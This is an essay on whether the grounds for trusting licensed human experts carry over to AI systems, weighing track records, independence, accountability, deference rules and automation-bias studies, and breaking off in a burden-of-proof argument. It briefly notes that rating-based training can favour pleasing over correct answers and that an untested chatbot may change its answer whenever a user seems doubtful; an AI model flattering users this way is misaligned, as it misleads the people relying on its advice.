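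## Why we trust credentialed experts, and whether the same grounds hold for AI systems

Patients rarely ask a new doctor for the kind of evidence in the FDA's seven steps. They don't know the doctor's error rate, and the doctor probably doesn't either. They rely on the doctor's licence, hospital job and reputation. If this is reasonable, it may be unfair to demand trials and error rates from an AI system that does the same work. That depends on what patients can infer from a licence and how much of the same information an AI developer could supply.

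### How a novice chooses between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, someone who knows little about a subject, can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree about it. Suppose a man with a painful knee sees two surgeons. One wants to operate, and the other recommends exercises. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a person in this position could use:

1. the arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's
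2. whether other experts agree
3. what people who are qualified to judge experts think of the two, which includes their credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) applies questions of this kind to AI systems because, in some situations, they function much like human advisers. A newly released system can supply little of what is on the list.

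The patient cannot judge most of what the surgeons say about cartilage, so he has to go by how they argue. He might notice that one surgeon answers the other's objections while the other leaves his unanswered. Goldman thinks this can be real evidence, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is good at debating. Smoothness is an even worse guide with a chatbot, which produces a fluent reply to almost any objection whether or not its first answer was right. The Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, complains about "black-box expertise", in which human experts announce a conclusion but withhold their method or evidence. Its examples include a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey could presumably publish its method if enough people insisted, but the developer of an opaque AI system may have no line of reasoning to publish.

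Agreement is worth more or less depending on how the experts came to agree. Let H be the claim that the knee needs an operation, and read the vertical bar as "given". If surgeons X and Y both assert H, the likelihood ratio for their joint testimony is

[P(X asserts H | H) ÷ P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | H, and X asserts H) ÷ P(Y asserts H | not H, and X asserts H)]

Suppose surgeons X and Y each recommend an operation for 90% of the patients who need one and 20% of those who don't. X's recommendation then multiplies the odds that a patient needs the operation by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. If Y makes up her mind independently, her recommendation multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, for a total of about 20. If Y repeats whatever X says, she will agree with X whether or not the patient needs the operation, so her recommendation adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers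 believe everything he tells them, so that even a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail, for example, when ten careful doctors have all decided to follow the same surgeon, because their choice is some evidence that he is good. The agreement of ten copies of one AI model doesn't provide this kind of evidence, since the copies did not choose which model to be.

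A surgeon who recommends an operation may earn more by performing it. Similarly, an AI system's developer earns money from the system, and usually also ran the only tests of it. Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour pleasing answers over correct ones. Goldman says that novices have particular trouble judging experts when a whole field shares a bias. All the large AI developers have an interest in people using AI, so a second developer's favourable opinion doesn't rule out bias.

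Goldman is most hopeful about track records. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but he can look at the sky on the predicted day. He can therefore keep a record of the astronomer's predictions without learning any astronomy. A new AI system has no record, but testers can build one quickly, and this kind of evidence can end up far stronger for an AI system than for a human expert. A hospital can run a program on thousands of old scans in a few days, whereas hardly any patient can find out how often a surgeon's advice turned out to be wrong.

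*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a less hopeful reply to Goldman, accepts that novices cannot settle the experts' question for themselves, but doubts that they will reliably reach better justified judgements by assessing the experts. If that is right, someone else needs to have assessed the experts before the man with the bad knee arrives, which is roughly the purpose of a licence.

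### What a medical licence certifies

In Britain, a doctor qualifies by passing exams and then works under supervision before the General Medical Council grants full registration. After that the doctor has regular appraisals, and the council normally decides every five years whether to renew the licence. Doctors must have insurance or similar cover, and patients harmed by their negligence can claim compensation. A tribunal can suspend doctors or strike them off the register. Other countries' systems differ in detail but tend to have the same parts.

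| Part of the licence | What it tells a patient | Closest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | The doctor knows the field | Benchmark scores |
| Supervised practice | Senior doctors have watched him treat real patients | Silent running, then supervised use |
| Continuing review | His work has stayed acceptable | Monitoring, with new tests after each update |
| Liability | Someone must answer for harm | Developer or hospital, depending on law and contract |
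| Power to revoke | Doctors found to be dangerous must stop | Withdrawal by a regulator, hospital or developer |

A new system often arrives with only the first of these. Hospitals and regulators can add the rest, but this takes time, and a licence is informative partly because of how long its holder has practised. Suppose 2% of newly licensed doctors are dangerous, and each year review and complaints remove a fifth of those who remain. After five years about a third of them are left (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so the share of dangerous doctors has fallen from 2% to about 0.7%. A patient who sees a doctor with five years' practice benefits from this filter without knowing anything about the doctor. There has been no time to remove the bad AI systems from those released last week.

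Doctors also have a reason to be careful with the next patient because they can be held liable for harm and can lose their licence. An AI system has no such reason, though its developer may have one if, and only if, the law or a contract makes the developer pay for the harm. A developer far from the hospital may also never hear of the harm.

The exam is the part that AI systems pass most easily, and people are used to inferring a lot from it, with some justification when the candidate is human. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken an exam with simulated patients. For each drop of two standard deviations in communication score (roughly the gap between an average candidate and one near the bottom), doctors later had about 38% more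 complaints upheld by the authorities. In Kane's terms, this is evidence for the step from exam to practice.

Passing a written medical exam is good evidence that a person can care for patients because of how people come to pass it. A student cannot memorise every question an examiner might ask, so she has to learn the subject. She also spends years on hospital wards, where she learns to notice when a patient is frightened or has left something out. She had ordinary good sense before she started, so nobody has to test whether she can tell a patient from a visitor. The exam doesn't measure this good sense or what she learned on the wards, but people who pass it usually have both.

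A language model can get the same mark after processing far more text than any student could read, possibly including the exam questions, and without ever having been on a ward. The exam is informative because marks correlate with practical performance in human candidates. There is no reason to assume that this correlation holds for machines, and someone would have to measure both in a range of AI systems to find out. Where researchers have looked, as in the study of patients who consulted chatbots, good exam marks went with poor results in use. Machines also have weaknesses that we would not expect from our experience with people. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A person who could identify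 as many objects as those classifiers would not make that mistake, so an examiner of humans has no reason to test for it.

### Where credentialed experts do badly

Human experts can also perform worse than their credentials suggest. Psychologists have compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas since the middle of the twentieth century. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour. The professionals weighed the evidence in their heads, while the mechanical method combined it by a fixed rule. Both were used to predict matters such as diagnoses, treatment success and whether offenders would commit further crimes.

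The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the professionals were clearly better in 8, and the two performed about equally in the other 65. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate, and the general pattern held regardless of the professionals' experience or the kind of task. Professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although most of them probably expected the interview to help.

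This is a good reason not to assume that a licensed professional outperforms a machine, but a much weaker reason to rely on a new machine. The formulas in these studies were mostly simple and made for one task, and researchers had compared their predictions with actual outcomes. An untested AI system is like a formula before it was studied, when nobody yet knew how it would compare with professionals.

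Some experts develop excellent judgement, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when this happens. Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly without being able to explain them. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback. For example, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes recognise that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it. Stock pickers and people who forecast politics years ahead work in environments too irregular to develop such judgement, however long their experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's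 confidence is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

The conditions are also useful for judging AI systems. No system can predict accurately from cues that carry almost no information, though a formula may still beat people in such cases because it applies weak cues consistently. Feedback matters too, because a program trained on scans that radiologists have labelled, with no biopsies or later records, only gets feedback about what radiologists think. It can learn to agree with them very closely and repeat their mistakes.

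Forensic science shows how long a profession can go without learning its error rate. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, examined methods for matching traces such as fingerprints, bite marks and bullets. Courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century, and examiners had often claimed that they practically never made mistakes. The report found only two properly designed studies of examiners' error rates. In each, researchers who knew the true source of every print gave examiners pairs to compare and counted the wrong answers. The table covers pairs from different people on which the examiner reached a definite conclusion.

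| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

Clerical mistakes may explain 35 of the 42 errors in the Miami study. Without them, the observed error rate is 1 in 137 and the upper limit is 1 in 73. Whether to exclude them depends on the claim being made, since a clerical mistake can also send an innocent person to prison.

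The differences matter a great deal to a jury. Suppose that, on the other evidence, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the accused left a print, and that examiners declare a match for 90% of true pairs. If they also wrongly declare a match for 1 in 306 false pairs, a match raises the probability to about 74%. If they do so for 1 in 18 false pairs, the probability rises only to about 14%.

PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis was valid but had a higher error rate than jurors probably expected, and that bite-mark analysis was scientifically invalid. The US Department of Justice declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on which forensic evidence courts should admit. PCAST's most relevant finding for AI is a general one: experience, certification programmes and codes of ethics cannot replace evidence that a method works. A certificate shows that an examiner can apply the method as her profession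 teaches it. If nobody has tested the method, even the best-qualified examiner may apply it correctly and get wrong answers.

### The parity argument

Critics who refuse to rely on opaque AI systems may be applying a double standard if they rely on doctors who use treatments they don't fully understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a full account of its effects. Doctors had good evidence that these drugs helped, while treatments with persuasive theories behind them have sometimes done harm. London therefore thinks that showing a system is accurate at a particular task matters more than explaining how it works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán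 and Jongsma add that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for how they use them.

The parity argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A patient can be justified in relying on a doctor whose reasoning she cannot follow.
2. What justifies her is good evidence that the doctor is reliable.
3. There can be equally good evidence that an opaque AI system is reliable.
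4. Therefore she can be equally justified in relying on the system.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise, but the doctor's reasoning is only mildly opaque to his patient. She can ask why he ruled out an infection, and a second doctor can read his notes and disagree. Durán and Jongsma answer that people also tend to explain their decisions after making them, and they cite Zerilli and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can inspect human decisions effectively. This seems a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation from a machine, but a weaker reply to the narrower objection that a doctor's colleagues can often catch a particular mistake by going through his reasons.

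*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), by Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, considers a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. Even a system with an excellent record can malfunction, and this doctor could not tell if it had. They conclude that, because so much depends on the prediction, he doesn't know whether the cancer will return, even when the prediction is true and he has evidence that the system is reliable. Whether or not their theory of knowledge is right, a doctor is safer relying on a system whose failures he can sometimes recognise than on one whose failures he can never recognise, even if both fail equally often.

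People most often misuse the argument at premise 3, that there *can* be good evidence about an opaque system. London, like Durán and Jongsma, has tested systems in mind. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise argues for treating some AI systems as authorities because of their *demonstrated* reliability. For a system that nobody independent has tested, premise 3 is so far false. The parity argument may show that opacity doesn't rule out relying on a system, but it cannot replace the missing tests.

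Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability can justify believing an output without justifying any particular action. They imagine a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the program's estimate. The choice depends on how they weigh the harm of delaying treatment against the harm of side effects, and Durán and Jongsma want doctors to make it together with the family.

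### Does someone have to answer for the output?

Koskinen objects to the second premise. She starts from the view, shared by many philosophers of science, that because modern research is so specialised, scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they could not check. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis relies on the statistician's skill and trusts her not to invent results or cut corners. Only someone who can be held responsible can betray that trust. Science therefore depends on relationships between accountable people, which reviewers, training and record-keeping help to control.

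Instruments used to fit this picture quite easily. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but somebody does, and she can trust that person to have built it properly. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where we trust the engineers. She argues that scientists cannot trust essentially opaque AI systems in this way, because even the developers cannot know all the relevant steps. In her view, no one can take full, informed responsibility for what such a system does, including any value judgements it contains, so scientists who use it are relying on it blindly. She agrees that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how researchers justify using these systems, but thinks that they leave out accountability.

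She also considers whether a scientist and her AI system could count as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this for some instruments if the person can monitor how the instrument is working, but essential opacity prevents the scientist from monitoring an AI system in this way. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement. AI systems could then qualify, but the scientist would be vouching for something she cannot oversee.

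*Of Opaque Oracles* answers Koskinen with the case of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its workings are opaque, but scientists rely on it with good reason. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest whose organisers gave entrants the chemical sequences of proteins and asked them to predict the shapes, which laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold2's predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. A biologist who knows this can rely on the program without anyone understanding every step of it, but she still has to trust the organisers to have kept the answers secret and scored the entries honestly.

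*Living with Uncertainty* instead replies that developers can be responsible for an opaque system even though they cannot trace all its processing. Purely human research also involves some unavoidable uncertainty, and people still hold researchers responsible for it. A developer who skipped the obvious tests or hid a known fault has done something wrong, even if they could not have explained each output.

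Koskinen's requirement that someone must fully understand an instrument seems too strong, and aspirin is a good counterexample. She could reply that aspirin makes no decisions, whereas a program that sorts scans has a built-in trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. But the people who choose the cut-off can answer for that trade-off if they have measured its effects.

Accountability still matters as evidence, apart from its moral importance. A test record covers only cases that have already happened. When something unexpected happens, patients depend on someone to notice, report and correct it, and people who must answer for the harm have more reason to do so. If two programs have identical test results, but only one developer publishes its program's failures and accepts liability, that developer's program is safer to rely on.

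### One error in every copy

A second doctor can also catch mistakes that a second copy of a program may repeat, even if the doctors and the program are equally reliable on average. Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of cases of a disease, and their mistakes are independent. A patient with the disease who sees both has a 1% chance that both will miss it. If she instead consults two copies of a program that also misses 10% of cases, and the copies always give the same answer, her chance of a missed diagnosis is still 10%, so the second copy doesn't help.

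A widely used AI system can repeat the same error everywhere. Suppose a program used in 500 hospitals gives wrong answers for 2% of patients, all of whom have a certain type of implant. The doctors it replaced were also wrong about 2% of patients, but each tended to make somewhat different mistakes. A patient with the implant might then have gotten the right answer by going to another hospital. Now every hospital gives her the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

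Human experts are not fully independent either. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, three FBI fingerprint examiners matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and a further examiner appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to another man. The later examiners knew the first one's conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among four people working separately. Doctors who trained from the same textbook can also share a mistake. AI systems differ from human experts only in degree here, but the difference is large, because it would take a profession great effort to become as uniform as a thousand copies of one program are from the start.

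Using copies of the same AI system in many hospitals also has an advantage. Once a developer finds and corrects a fault, every hospital can have the correction within days, while a medical profession may take years to give up a bad habit. Whether this makes up for the shared errors depends on how soon somebody notices them. This is a reason for hospitals to have people, or a quite different system, review some cases, since their disagreements with the program can reveal its errors.

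### Expert or instrument?

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare AI systems with experts. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a lecture on deference, Boisseau objects to the "unscrupulous" way people present such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. Her article *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), summarised on PhilPeople, challenges the analogy behind the parity argument. She disputes the inference that outsiders should trust experts and AI systems in the same blind way because both are somewhat opaque to them.

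Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, as an expert can, not to prove that it *is* an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that medicine looks for causes while AI finds statistical correlations, so for now AI should be one more useful tool in doctors' hands. London's examples weigh against making this a general rule, because doctors have often sensibly relied on treatments without understanding why they worked. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI system can be an expert, since expertise requires understanding, but allows that a person who has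 properly mastered a system can form a hybrid expert with it, and that others may have a duty to rely on this pair.

Instruments and experts both need testing, so which of the two we call an AI system matters less than it might seem when deciding whether to rely on it. Laboratories calibrate thermometers against known temperatures, and PCAST's two studies tested fingerprint examiners in much the same way. The label does affect who should catch mistakes. A trained user has to recognize when an instrument's readings are off, as a radiographer does with a scanner. A system that takes an expert's place needs an equivalent of the licensing body, which examines experts on behalf of people who can't do so themselves. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about her chest pain usually has neither protection.

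## How much weight to give an AI system that disagrees with an expert

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but a program she is trying out classifies it as cancer. She could ignore the program, accept its answer, or give both answers some weight. Philosophers have long debated this choice for disagreements between people. Much of the debate applies to AI too, but most of the advice depends on her knowing roughly how reliable the program is.

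### Replacing one's own reasons

According to preemptionism, when a source is more reliable than you on a question, its verdict should replace your own reasons, not just be added to them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) illustrates it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. He knows that he is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither affects his decision.

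The main argument for preemptionism is about track records. Suppose the program is right about 90% of moles and the dermatologist about 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 moles, the results would be:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 720 | 80 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 180 | 20 |

The expert is right 800 times if she always goes by her own judgement and 900 times if she always follows the program. If she gives the program some extra weight, she might follow it in half of their disagreements, without being able to tell which half she should. She is then right 850 times: the 720 times they are both right, half of the 180 times only the program is right, and half of the 80 times only she is right. Raz concluded that she can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgement replace hers.

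Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### Weighing all the evidence

Critics defend the total evidence view, which is that you should weigh an authority's judgment, often very strong evidence, with everything else you know. Lackey compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors listen to the experts on both sides and reach their own verdict, and nobody tells them to adopt an expert's opinion without considering the other evidence.

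Lackey makes two replies to the track-record argument. First, someone could weigh her own reasons and still follow the authority every time, because its verdict always outweighs them, and she would be just as accurate as if she had discarded them. Second, she could do better than the authority by following it except when its verdict is highly doubtful. A preemptionist can answer that a dermatologist who can reliably recognise the program's mistakes is the better judge of those cases, so the program has no authority over her there. That may be true, but she can only identify those cases by continuing to use her own reasons.

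Overruling the program raises the expert's accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it. She is typically right in only 80 of 260 disagreements (31%), so she needs more than her usual confidence to overrule the program.

The best-known objection to preemption is about a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he is surer that he shouldn't take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to his health. Lackey asks how the advice could even seem outrageous to someone who had set aside all his other reasons. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends preemption, points out that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so a layperson shouldn't reject a judgement just because it seems outrageous. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes other warning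 signs that Thomas Grundmann thinks a layperson can use: other authorities disagree, the expert has made a logical mistake, or the claim conflicts with another field. These signs would expose the advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, but they might not expose a chatbot that recommends double the correct dose, because only someone who works out the dose would notice.

An authority can also lack information that a less expert person has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor probably knew best, but he seems never to have considered Bocheński's reasons. If Bocheński had known about a storm on the new route, he would have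 been wrong to set that knowledge aside.

Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, takes a position between the two views. If your own reasons support the authority's verdict, you should keep them, because two reasons usually support a belief better than one. If they oppose it, you should give them no weight, since a real authority has probably already considered them. Preemptionists object that keeping the supporting reasons counts them twice if the authority relied on them too. Dormandy replies that they are still useful if the authority turns out to be a fraud. Lackey similarly warns that anyone who relied only on an authority and then has to reject it is left with very little evidence. This matters particularly with a new AI system, which is more likely than an established one to prove unreliable, so the dermatologist should write down her own reasons even when the program agrees with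 her.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when applied to AI. People who know that a system has an excellent record may assume it has considered everything they have noticed. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, which can alert others to a problem, but many AI systems show no such signs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output may also be left with no medical reasons for her diagnosis.

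Lange therefore favours a total evidence view. His rule is that users should defer to an AI system with demonstrated superior reliability, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
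4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Deferring to an AI system by default, with exceptions, looks closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. It is still practical, because a busy doctor cannot weigh every output from scratch. However, Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for this deference, and the conditions are harder to apply to an unvalidated one.

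If nobody has validated the program for anything, every question lies outside its validated domain, so the first condition alone rules out deference. The dermatologist can still treat the program's answer as a reason to look at the mole again or take a biopsy, because she would be checking the answer rather than relying on it.

A lack of evidence of bias means little if nobody has looked for bias, so a developer's statement that it has received no complaints is not enough to meet the second condition.

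To apply the third condition, a user has to know whether the two sources are comparably reliable. Jäger says that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If the program's accuracy is unknown, the dermatologist can't tell whether it is much more reliable than she is, about as reliable, or much less. She may herself be a comparable authority who disagrees with it. She could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the program's answer, which would be much more useful than asking a second product built on the same model.

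The fourth condition requires her to know what information the program received. If it was given only a photograph, its assessment can't account for the mole having doubled in size since June. Lange suggests giving the system such information and asking for a new assessment. But an untested chatbot may change its answer whenever a user seems doubtful, so a changed answer doesn't show that it used the new fact properly. She could also add an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's favourite colour. If that changes the answer too, its revisions deserve little weight.

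### What agreement and disagreement are worth

In the table above, the program and the dermatologist agree on 740 moles and are right on 720 of them, or 97%. They disagree on 260, and the program is right on 180 of those, or 69%. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that their shared answer is right. When they disagree, the program is more likely to be right than the dermatologist, but it is still wrong nearly a third of the time.

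The 69% is an average, and the odds can be quite different in a particular disagreement. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 moles are cancerous, and that each party is equally accurate on cancerous and harmless moles. The disagreements then divide as follows:

| | Cancerous | Harmless | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program says cancer, dermatologist says harmless | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Program says harmless, dermatologist says cancer | 16 | 144 | 90% |

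In the 100 cases where only the program says cancer, the less accurate dermatologist is more likely to be right, because most moles are harmless. If she follows the program except in those cases, she is right 900 − 36 + 64 = 928 times, which is better than either of them alone. Weighing the evidence therefore works better than preemption here. But to find the better rule, she needs to know both error rates and the proportion of moles that are cancerous.

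She should not send those 100 patients home either, because a 36% chance of cancer is easily enough to justify a biopsy. The same reasoning about consequences justified a second scan for the screening patient with a 15% chance of disease. Dormandy argues that if an authority is right 70% of the time, you are right 60% of the time, and you particularly want to avoid error, the best response to a disagreement may be to suspend judgement. In medicine, suspending judgement often means ordering another test.

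### Shared errors

All of these figures assume independent errors, but a program trained on dermatologists' labels may repeat their mistakes. If the program is still right 90% of the time and the dermatologist 80%, the results depend on how often both are wrong about the same mole:

| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | Program right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 74% | 97% | 69% |
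| 6% | 82% | 93% | 78% |
| 10% (every program error shared) | 90% | 89% | 100% |

In the last row, agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the program's answer alone, which is right 90% of the time. The dermatologist makes every mistake that the program makes, so her agreement adds nothing, and she is wrong whenever they disagree. Shared errors therefore make agreement less valuable and strengthen the case for following the more accurate party in a disagreement.

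Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and did not allow for the overlap between the two. People who look at the AI's answer first may also repeat its errors. A dermatologist who records her own opinion before she sees the output at least prevents it from influencing her initial judgement.

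### When nobody knows the AI's accuracy

For an unvalidated program, the 90% is missing. If the dermatologist is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and a is the program's accuracy, the probability that the program is right in a disagreement is, on average,

0.2a ÷ [0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)]

This is 27% if the program is right 60% of the time, 50% if it is right 80% of the time, and 96% if it is right 99% of the time. She cannot tell from the disagreement which figure to use, and in practice she may not know her own accuracy either.

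The disagreement provides a little evidence about the program. Suppose the doctor thinks the program is equally likely to be right 60% or 95% of the time. A 60% program would disagree with her about 44% of moles, and a 95% program about only 23%. After one disagreement, the probability that she has the 60% program rises from 50% to about 66%, and the program has about a 46% chance of being right about this mole. She has good reason to order a test but hardly any reason to prefer either opinion.

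A hospital can learn whether the program or the expert is more accurate by following up only the cases where they disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 260 of 1,000 moles, and biopsies show that the program was right on 180 and the expert on 80. The program was then right on 100 more moles, so its accuracy is 10 percentage points higher. To learn how often both are wrong, the hospital also has to follow up a random sample of the cases where they agree.

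### What people do in practice

People can over-rely on an AI system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. Both errors reduce the benefit of working with AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which tested systems that are now old. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, that would put an average pair at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results. The pairs did better than either party alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better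 at recognising when to ignore the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work by automatically finding new experiments and adding them to the analysis. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so this is not clear evidence that pairs have got worse, but the shortfall remains with newer research included. The comparison is demanding because it measures the pair against whichever party does better alone. A doctor whose accuracy rises from 80% to 86% with a program that is right 90% of the time still does worse than the program alone, but her patients benefit. With an unvalidated system, nobody knows in advance whether the expert or the system is more accurate.

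In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues found signs that doctors relied too little on GPT-4. They gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use it. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so its advice could have helped a great deal, but access to it was not enough for doctors to benefit.

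The opposite danger is that doctors follow AI advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025 preprint) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who received the original advice. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training did not fully protect them. The trial was small, and real advice would probably contain fewer errors.

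People's general attitudes may also influence how far they defer to AI. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people about imagined decisions in areas such as criminal justice and job matching. Those who trusted automation more in general were more inclined to defer to AI. The respondents were computer science students and people recruited through them, and the study asked about attitudes without observing any decisions. If real users behave the same way, some will defer to a new system because they trust automation in general, before they have any evidence about that system.

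### Can a human check replace validation?

Hospitals and developers sometimes propose releasing an unvalidated system as long as a professional reviews every output. The idea has some merit. Lange argues that users need to stay involved so that someone notices when one of his four conditions applies. Review also works well if the reviewer can check each output, for example by ordering a biopsy.

Usually the reviewer has only her own opinion to weigh against the program's answer. Suppose reviewers correct 40% of a program's wrong answers and mistakenly overrule 5% of its right ones. If the program is right 90% of the time, the final answers are right 0.95 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% = 89.5% of the time, slightly less than without review. If the program is right 60% of the time, the result is 0.95 × 60% + 0.40 × 40% = 73%. That is better than the program alone, but patients would be better off with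 a doctor who is right 80% of the time and never sees the program's output. The hospital can't tell which situation it is in without measuring the program's accuracy, so human review doesn't remove the need for validation.

The quality of the check may also decline over time. Lange hopes that doctors who keep weighing outputs against their own reasoning will keep their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. But the doctors remained in charge of every examination,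 which suggests that formal control is not enough to preserve skill.

A hospital that wants to rely on its reviewers can test them as Qazi and colleagues tested their doctors, by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should use old cases, so that no patient is at risk, and include enough correct outputs to measure how often reviewers wrongly overrule the program. It should repeat the test after a year of routine use, when reviewers have grown used to the program being right.

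## Who has to prove that the system works

Nobody is keen to pay for trials, follow-up studies and tests with planted errors. A hospital may think the developer should show that its program works, while the developer may reply that nobody has shown that it doesn't. Most of the evidence about an unvalidated system is missing, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose the argument at first.

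### The case for burdening those who offer or use the system

The argument for placing the burden on the developer, or on an institution that makes decisions with the system, runs roughly as follows:

1. They claim that the system works for a certain job.
2. They hold most of the evidence about it, or can get that evidence most cheaply.
3. They gain when people rely on it, while others bear much of the harm from its errors.
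4. Whoever makes a claim, holds the evidence and gains from being believed should have to support the claim.
5. Therefore they should have to show that the system works before anyone relies on it.

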